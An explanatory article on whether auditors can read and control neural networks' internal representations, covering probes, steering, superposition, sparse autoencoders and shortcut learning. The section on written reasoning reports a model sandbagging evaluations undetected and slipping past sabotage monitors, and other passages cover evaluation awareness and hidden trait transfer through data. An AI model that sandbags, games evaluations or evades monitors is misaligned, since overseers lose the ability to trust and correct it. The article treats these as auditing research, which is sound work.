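# Can auditors understand and control what neural networks represent internally?

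## What activations are and what an auditor wants from them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Developers choose the network's layout, its training data and a score for good performance, but they don't write the steps by hand. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the score is high. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind the abilities their systems learn this way.

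As a neural network turns an input into an output, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability is the study of what these numbers mean. An auditor has the narrower, more practical aim of finding out whether a particular network has a property that its developers or users would object to, such as relying on the wrong cue or behaving well only when it is being tested.

An auditor cannot infer from a network's good answers how it reached them, because it may use a method that no person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add and carry, but the transformer had learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

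### One word's path through a transformer

Most work on auditing concerns language models, which predict the next word of a text. Nearly all of these are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, typically several thousand in a large model. The word "bank" in "The heron stood on the river bank" gets the same vector from this table as it would in a sentence about a bank that lends money.

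The vector then passes through the model's layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that here the position of "bank" can receive something about "river". The second part, a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

vector after the layer = vector before + attention update + perceptron update

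Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes it as a shared memory for all the layers. It starts out encoding little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer it holds the information the model needs for its prediction.

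A final matrix, the unembedding, has one row per vocabulary token and turns that last vector into scores for the next token. To score a token, the model multiplies its row and the vector entry by entry and adds up the products. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. A token that scores 2 points more than another is about seven times as probable. The word "account" should score low after "river bank" and much higher after "savings bank". The model starts from the same vector for "bank" in both cases, so the difference comes from the layers in between.

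An activation here is the vector at one layer for one token position. A model with 60 layers and vectors of 5,000 entries produces 60,000 activations, or 300 million numbers, when it processes a page of 1,000 tokens.

Each perceptron contains neurons, which were the natural place to start looking. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, passes it through a simple function (such as one that sets negative values to zero) and outputs a single number. If each neuron stood for one concept, an auditor could label them one by one. But Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, possibly because networks pack more features into their activations than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Much of the field has therefore turned from studying neurons to studying directions.

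### Directions, probes and steering

A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the activations. A concept lies along a direction if the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends in that direction. An example with three numbers instead of several thousand shows how this works.

Let the activation be (2, 1, 0), and suppose that the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for "this text is about water". To read the activation, multiply entry by entry and add:

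2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2

To steer the model, the auditor adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running. Three times the direction is (1.8, 2.4, 0), so the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4, 0), and the new reading is 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5. The reading rises by the multiplier, 3, because the direction has length one (0.36 + 0.64 = 1). Subtracting twice the direction from the original activation gives (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has a reading of 0. Researchers call this removal ablation.

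The later layers then compute with the altered vector as if the earlier layers had produced it. The addition always produces the new reading, but its effect on what the model writes is not guaranteed. The addition also shifts readings along other directions, which is one source of steering's side effects.

Auditors usually find a direction with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. The auditor collects texts about water and texts about other things, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The auditor then fits the weights and threshold that best separate the two groups. In the simplest probes, the weights form a vector, which is the direction. With a threshold of 1.5, the activation above, at 2, would count as being about water. Another method, which takes less computation, finds a direction by subtracting the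 average activation of one group from the average of the other.

A probe can only find concepts that its maker thought to label. It may also succeed for the wrong reason. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations in the activations and do not identify causes. If every text about water in the collection was also about birds, a probe trained to detect water might be detecting birds. In reverse engineering, the other main approach, researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. This is slower, but it can reveal concepts that nobody had listed.

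Both approaches usually assume that concepts lie along directions, and the transformer's design gives some reason to expect this. The unembedding computes each token's score as the dot product of the activation with a row of its matrix, every neuron starts with a similar weighted sum, and each layer adds its output to the activations passed to the next. The next layer can therefore easily use information that lies along a direction. *Verbalizable Representations* lists many different things that researchers have found encoded as vectors, including a word's part of speech, the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and awareness of being evaluated.

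The assumption does not always hold. Some language models encode the days of the week roughly on a circle. Tuesday and Sunday then give the same reading along a direction that points at Monday, because both are one step away from it, so an auditor needs a second direction to tell them apart. Steering is more awkward, because adding a multiple of a single direction pushes the activation off the circle to a point that corresponds to no day. To get from Monday to Tuesday, the auditor has to rotate the activation.

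### Who audits, and what they can see

Developers' own teams do most of the auditing that involves activations, since they hold the models. Outside evaluators do the next largest share. One is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, often before release. Government bodies do the rest, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests models, and the European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

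An outside evaluator and the developer have to agree on the terms of an evaluation. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, it had access through an API (an interface for sending inputs to a model over the internet) and could see the model's written reasoning. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

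Auditors call access black-box when they have only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box when they have its activations or weights. In practice, there are more than two levels of access.

| Access to | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Send inputs and study the answers | How the model arrived at them |
| Written reasoning | Check the steps that the model writes before it answers | Any computation that it does not write out |
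| Activations | Apply probes, and steer if the access allows changes | How the weights produce the activations |
| Weights | Run the model privately, compute any activation, trace causes through the layers, retrain copies | Which examples taught the model a behaviour |
| Training data | Look for the source of a behaviour, or for cues that happened to predict the right answer | What the network learned from the data |

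These levels of access are not strictly cumulative. A developer could show an auditor some training data but withhold the weights, or run the auditor's probe in-house and share only the readings. The weights are what a developer most wants to protect from theft, so it has a reason to offer the kinds of access in the upper rows of the table first.

### Why written reasoning may not be enough

Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, and if it were a complete record of how a model reaches its answers, few auditors would need anything below the second row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, leads the company's models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. A person or a second model can then search that text for signs of trouble. Researchers use the term "monitorability"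 for how well such checks work.

The text a model writes is informative for a mechanical reason. A standard transformer can do only as much computation for one token as its layers allow. When it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next token, and the model can use it in another pass through all its layers. Hard problems therefore push the model to write down its work. This pressure weakens as a single pass becomes more powerful, and an auditor learns less from the text if the model can shape it at will.

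Both changes are now under way. As late as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over their written reasoning, and described this as a safety advantage. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released six months later, has much more control. The trade publication Forkast reports that its controllability score is 60.9%, up from 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of their extended thinking.

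Astra's reasoning is also less useful to a monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, and significantly lower scores than Sol's at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

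OpenAI cautions that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the testers told the model to evade. The company saw no sign of steganography, the concealment of one message inside another, and infers that evasion may be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also drew about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but a drop in flags is weaker evidence when the model has also become harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

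Astra's design may be part of the explanation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that the model uses "recurrent depth". Such a model, also called a looped transformer, sends the residual stream through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. More of the computation then happens in activations, so less of it has to appear as text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

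Even without loops, the trend would probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI examined two proxies for monitorability, which were how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models can do more without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lowering it is a central aim of the first stage of training. Models' control over their written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought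 monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled further evidence for the link with perplexity and urged every leading developer to publish its own figures.

The main argument for giving auditors access to a model's activations is that they carry computation the model doesn't write down. For example, cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a model's recognition that it is being tested may appear in its written reasoning or be visible only internally, in which case an auditor who has only the text will miss it.

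Activations do not come with labels, and any label someone gives them may be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network: knowledge of its mechanisms should let people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. An auditor with the activation (2, 1, 0) therefore has three questions to answer. Can she read the representation, turning its numbers into a statement a person can understand? Is her reading true, or does the direction labelled "water" track birds? Can she change the representation predictably, so that raising the value along the "water" direction from 2 to 5 makes the model write about water without changing the rest of its behaviour?

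## How a network's signal and noise differ from its designers'

The accidental correlation that can lead a "water" probe to track birds can also occur in a network's own training data, where its effects are worse. If birds predict the right answer there, training may produce a network that relies on birds.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the desired ones. For the network, signal is whatever in the input helps to lower the loss, and noise is everything else. For its designers, signal is what they meant the network to use, and noise is what they meant it to ignore. The two often agree because designers choose the data and the loss with these intentions in mind. They differ when the data contain a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but isn't what the designers meant the network to use.

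### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a precise account of what a representation should keep in 2000. They called it the information bottleneck. On this account, a good representation minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

Here X is the input, Y is the label the network has to predict, and Z is the representation it computes from the input. The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

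The formula penalizes I(X;Z), the amount of information the representation retains about the input, and rewards I(Z;Y), the amount it reveals about the label. The constant β sets their relative weight. At β = 5, one more bit of information about the label justifies keeping up to five more bits about the input. Y is only the labels in the data, along with whatever correlates with them, so the designers' intentions do not appear in the formula.

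Suppose developers train a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, half of which come from patients with the disease. They intend it to use a shadow on the lung, which matches the label in 90% of the images. But one hospital treats most of the pneumonia cases, and its machine stamps a small marker in the corner of each image. The marker matches the label in 95% of the images.

Before the network sees an image, the label is uncertain by one bit. A cue that is right with probability p leaves an uncertainty of

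H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 0.47 bits for the shadow and 0.29 bits for the marker. The shadow therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about the label, and the marker provides 0.71.

Now suppose the representation has room for a single bit. Either cue takes up one bit, but the marker supplies more information, so keeping it gives the better score at every positive β. The network then reaches 95% accuracy, both in training and on new images from the same hospitals. If the developers move it to a hospital where the marker is unrelated to disease, its accuracy falls to chance (50%). A network that had kept the shadow would still be 90% accurate there.

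More room in the representation does not necessarily help. The table adds the case where the representation keeps both cues, assuming their errors are independent.

| Representation keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 2 | Accuracy in training | Accuracy when the marker stops predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Shadow | 1 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 90% | 90% |
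| Marker | 1 | 0.71 | −0.43 | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 1.58 | 0.83 | −0.07 | 95% | 50% |

A network that keeps both cues gets a better score than one that keeps only the marker, but only if β is above about 5. Even then, it is no more accurate. When the cues disagree, the marker is right about twice as often as the shadow, so the most accurate rule always follows the marker. The shadow therefore changes the network's confidence but never its answer. A probe would still find the shadow in the network's activations, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the network works as intended.

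### Whether real networks compress

If real networks discarded their noise as the formula prescribes, an auditor could assume that what remained in the later layers mattered to the output. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks do something close to this. They estimated both kinds of mutual information at each stage of training. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), they described a quick "fitting" phase, in which I(Z;Y) rises, and then a long "compression" phase, in which I(X;Z) shrinks. The result was surprising because the loss contained no term that rewarded compression. They attributed networks' success on new data to this compression.

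Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged this the following year. According to *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), they saw compression only in networks whose neurons use a saturating function, such as tanh, which flattens large values towards 1 or −1. The measurement method may explain this, because researchers estimate mutual information by sorting activation values into bins. As the weights grow during training, tanh pushes more values into the outermost bins, and the estimate falls even if the network still distinguishes the inputs. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) also cites work that attributes the two phases to this binning.

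Later experiments did not restore the original claim. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) surveys further work, in which one group saw compression consistently only in the output layer and a 2021 review concluded that compression was more likely absent than present. These results don't rule out compression, but they make the information bottleneck safer as a definition of what is worth keeping than as a description of what trained networks keep, which may include a good deal they don't use.

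### Image patterns that people cannot see

People can see shortcuts such as a hospital's marker, but networks can also rely on patterns that no person would notice. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to see but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many researchers had regarded these as glitches. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the small changes alter real signal.

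Their definitions apply to a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f(x) is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, which means the feature tends to point towards the right class. If the shadow and the marker each take the value 1 or −1, the shadow has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the marker 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, and the loss does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

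To test whether non-robust features are real signal, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and picked a new class for each at random. They then altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the picture to the new class, and changed the label to match. A picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. It could not have learned this from the pictures' visible content, which was unrelated to the labels. The faint patterns that had changed the first network's classification from "dog" to "cat" must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats.

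This result has held up better than the broad reading of it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network's signal is less alien than it first appeared. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are less useful than ordinary ones, because a network can't build good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such bugs.

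The work gives auditors reason to doubt explanations that look sensible to people, because a method that shows only features people recognise may hide others that the network relies on just as much. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making explanations both understandable and faithful to the network requires changing how it is trained.

### Blank background as storage

A region of the input that people consider empty can also matter because of what the network writes there. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch as a token, much as a language model processes words. An attention map shows which patches the network draws on. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in several such models, some attention maps had bright spots scattered over plain background instead of outlining the object.

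The spots came from a few tokens whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others'. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, these tokens made up 2.37% of the total. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to occupy patches that closely resembled their neighbours, where the network could discard local detail with little loss.

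Darcet and colleagues trained probes to find out what these tokens contained. The probes correctly identified where in the image a token came from 41.7% of the time for normal tokens but 22.8% for the long ones. They did better with long tokens at identifying what the whole image showed. A probe identified the model of an aircraft 17.1% of the time from one normal token chosen at random, and 79.1% of the time from one long token. For makes of car, the figures were 10.8% and 85.2%. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network had learned to recognise redundant patches, discard their local content and reuse the space to store information about the whole image.

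If that is right, the network should stop storing information in background patches when it has somewhere else to put it. Darcet and colleagues added a few blank tokens, which they called registers, to the input and retrained. The long vectors disappeared from the patches. With DINOv2, the score of a method that finds objects from the network's internal maps rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on a standard test, but with another model, OpenCLIP, it fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

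*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identified a small set of neurons that create the long vectors, and used them to add registers to a trained model without retraining it. *ViT-5* (2026) now includes registers by default, and *VGGT-Ω* (2026) deliberately uses them to pass information between images.

An auditor who saw the original attention maps might have mistakenly dismissed the bright spots as noise or concluded that the network was using the sky as a shortcut to recognise aircraft. Only the probes showed that the vector at a patch of sky mostly encoded information about something other than the sky.

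### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Language models can learn a preference from training data that look like noise to every human reader. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it "subliminal learning"; *Nature* published the work in April 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training.

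Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open-weight models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that it does not appear when teacher and student derive from different base models. However, a related attack called phantom transfer has worked between different base models, from a Gemma teacher to a GPT-4.1 student. It hides a fondness for some person or country in ordinary written answers instead of in numbers.

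Nief and colleagues found the number version fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap form of retraining that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use. In one model from the Qwen family, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, 1.0% did at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect did not appear when all the weights were retrained instead.

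It also depended on Qwen's default instructions, which begin by telling the model that it is Qwen. When Nief and colleagues left these instructions out during testing, the rank-32 figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They then switched the LoRA correction on only at the word "Qwen", which recovered most of the effect in the animals they tested this way. Switching it on everywhere except that word recovered very little. The early perceptrons at "Qwen" appear to add a vector to the residual stream that carries the preference to the rest of the text.

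These limits make accidental transmission less likely than the first reports suggested, at least for open-weight models. OpenAI does not disclose how its retraining service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same limits apply to the models that showed the strongest effect.

Reading the number lists would not reveal the love of wolves, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that comparing a model's activations before and after training can. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for traits that nobody has named in advance by searching for a direction of change that stays consistent when a student learns different skills from the same teacher. The method cannot confirm that such a direction is a trait, and it will miss a trait that each dataset transmits in a different form.

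### Large variation and important variation

An auditor who has a network's activations still has to decide where in them to look. A natural starting point is the directions along which they vary most. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds these directions and ranks them by variance, a measure of how widely values spread around their average.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether variance is a good guide to importance. They trained a small network to identify two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries added up to an odd number. The network learned to identify both perfectly on new lists and had a separate output for each, so both mattered equally to its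 task.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. This difference need not reduce accuracy. Suppose the easy feature moves the activation to 3 or −3 along one direction, and the hard feature moves it to 1 or −1 along another. A threshold at zero along each direction perfectly separates the two values of each feature, even though the variances are 9 and 1.

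The hard feature could therefore disappear from a summary of the activations. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance until they kept at least four. Adding more easy features to the task moved the hard one into lower-ranked components. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders have a similar bias, since they are trained to reconstruct activations, and reconstructing the high-variance parts accurately reduces their error most.

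The researchers could steer the network to flip its answer about either feature without disturbing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed the smaller push, despite its small variance.

Two causes explain most of the gap. The first is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second is that networks can encode a complex feature in several ways. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods use different intermediate steps, which spread the feature's variance over more directions.

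The bias is common but not universal. Rare features took up less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, and transformers showed similar patterns. But in one image experiment, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while residual networks represented shape most strongly, which was the hardest of the three features to learn. Residual networks have a residual stream, as transformers do. Some training settings also reversed the bias in the small network.

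Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that stand out and overlook others that matter as much. Steering experiments only partly protect against this, because they can confirm that a feature affects the output but cannot show that the auditor has found every feature that does. Comparing networks can also miss features. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy one, so an auditor who compared a new model with an approved one could miss a complex ability that only the new model had.

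In principle the mismatch could be total, because useful computation does not require readable intermediate steps. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. It is too slow for many practical uses, which is some reason to expect that trained networks won't resemble it.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can nevertheless learn something new from a network's representations comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without training on human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many familiar human chess concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked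 for concepts that people did not already have.

With no labels to train a probe on, they used AlphaZero's own choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on the best. For each continuation it chose, Schut and colleagues found worse ones that it had rejected. They then looked for a vector v that separates the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

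Here z⁺ₜ is the activation at move t of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same move of a rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Keeping it small forces most of them to zero, which tends to exclude irrelevant detail. The method can find a concept that separates good plans from bad ones even if that concept contributes little to the overall variance, because it does not rank directions by variance. It does assume that each concept lies along a direction.

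Schut and colleagues discarded most of the vectors using two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. The second removed 27.1% of the remainder, because activations from human games could account for them as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could.

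Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

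| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined puzzle score rose from 25% before the lessons to 47% after them. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In an example from one of the eight, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square, while AlphaZero first used it to attack from another square, provoked a pawn move, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour displaces the pawn, which weakens the black king enough to justify giving up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

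The study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well people could predict the network in unfamiliar positions. This is close to Sharkey and colleagues' standard of understanding. But the evidence is thin, because the study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, and call the result a proof of concept. The study also required some of the best players in the world, and recovered a small number of concepts out of an unknown total.

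AlphaZero's objective partly explains why its style differs from a human's. Schut and colleagues note that its loss contains no penalty for winning slowly, whereas a tired human with a better position tries to simplify and finish. AlphaZero also learned against an opponent as strong as itself, so it gains nothing from moves that might only confuse an opponent into a mistake. The length of the game and the opponent's fatigue are therefore noise for AlphaZero, though a human player treats them as signal.

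### Underspecified objectives and data

One objection to much of the evidence above is that a network has done what it was trained to do if it learns a hospital's marker because the marker predicts the label better. On this view, the fault lies with the people whose loss and dataset did not express what they wanted. Researchers call a task underspecified when several different solutions fit its data and objective about equally well. The objection implies that designers should specify their tasks better and worry less about what happens inside the network.

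A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the objection. They started with a network trained to resist adversarial changes. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in this network's second-to-last layer. The new pictures kept mainly the features that the resistant network used. Ordinary training on them produced a network with good accuracy on both normal and attacked images. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate on normal images but had almost no resistance to attack. Only the training data differed, so changing the data changed which features the network used as signal.

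Developers can repair the pneumonia example in the same way, by adding images from hospitals where the marker is right only half the time. If these images make up a fraction q of the training set, the marker's overall accuracy is 0.95 − 0.45q, which drops below the shadow's 90% once q exceeds one ninth. Above that fraction, a one-bit representation allows more accurate predictions if it encodes the shadow instead of the marker.

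But the data and objective do not fully determine what a network treats as signal. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had already learned both an easy and a hard feature, and trained new classifiers on their activations, with both features equally predictive of the new label. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Nief and colleagues found that a student can match its teacher's numbers either by learning their statistics or by acquiring the teacher's animal preferences, and that the rank of the LoRA correction partly determines which it does. Whether a model stored information in blank image patches likewise depended on its size, and adding extra tokens stopped this without any change to the images.

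The objection is therefore right about where many shortcuts come from, but it is incomplete. When several solutions fit the data, the network's design and the course of training help determine which one it learns, and its accuracy on similar data may not show which one that was. Developers also have to know what to specify before they can improve the specification. The pneumonia network's developers could fix it by collecting images from other hospitals, but they would first need to suspect that it was relying on the marker, and an accuracy of 95% gives them no reason to suspect that.

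## Splitting activations into features or neurons

An auditor who doesn't suspect the hospital's marker won't train a probe to look for it. She needs a method that lists what a network represents without her having to name it first. Neurons once seemed to provide such a list, but many appeared to have several unrelated meanings, so most researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find better units. By 2026, after several disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders, some researchers were arguing that the field had abandoned neurons too soon.

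### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the explanation that much of the field accepted. Cats and cars had no known common property that would account for the response, so the neuron must have learned two separate functions during training.

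Superposition, the packing of more features into activations than there are neurons, offers a reason why that might happen. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap. Suppose that three features, A, B and C, have to share an activation with only two entries. Spacing them 120 degrees apart keeps them as far from one another as possible:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

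The table gives the reading along each direction, calculated as for the "water" direction, when every active feature has a strength of 1.

| Active features | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, B and C get false readings of −0.5, but a neuron that sets negative values to zero removes them. Two numbers can then represent three features without error. When A and B are active together, each gets a reading of only 0.5, which A would also get if it were active alone at half strength. When all three are active, the activation is the same as if none were.

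Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If A, B and C are each independently active 1% of the time, two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 57%.

Representing more features with the same neurons makes the confusion worse. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that represent five concepts, where activating "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If five directions lie 72 degrees apart, activating two that aren't neighbours gives each of them a reading of 0.19, while the absent concept between them reads 0.62. Real activations have thousands of entries, so they can fit a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, and any one pair interferes much less.

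Superposition makes neurons polysemantic. In the example with three features, the second neuron's activation is 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. A network could store two features in two neurons along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features.

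### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap but are rarely active together, researchers should be able to work out which few of them produced a given activation. To do this, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the first network's activations. The SAE learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than an activation has entries, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature.

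Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write out the steps. An encoder first turns the activation x into one score for each dictionary entry:

s = W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc

W_enc is a matrix with one row per entry, and the two b terms are constant vectors that the SAE learns. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves a list z. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps every score above a threshold that it learns separately for each entry. Next, a decoder multiplies each surviving score by its entry's direction and adds up the results:

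x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + S(z)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many entries. In a JumpReLU SAE, this second term is a constant times the number of non-zero scores. A TopK SAE omits it because k already limits that number.

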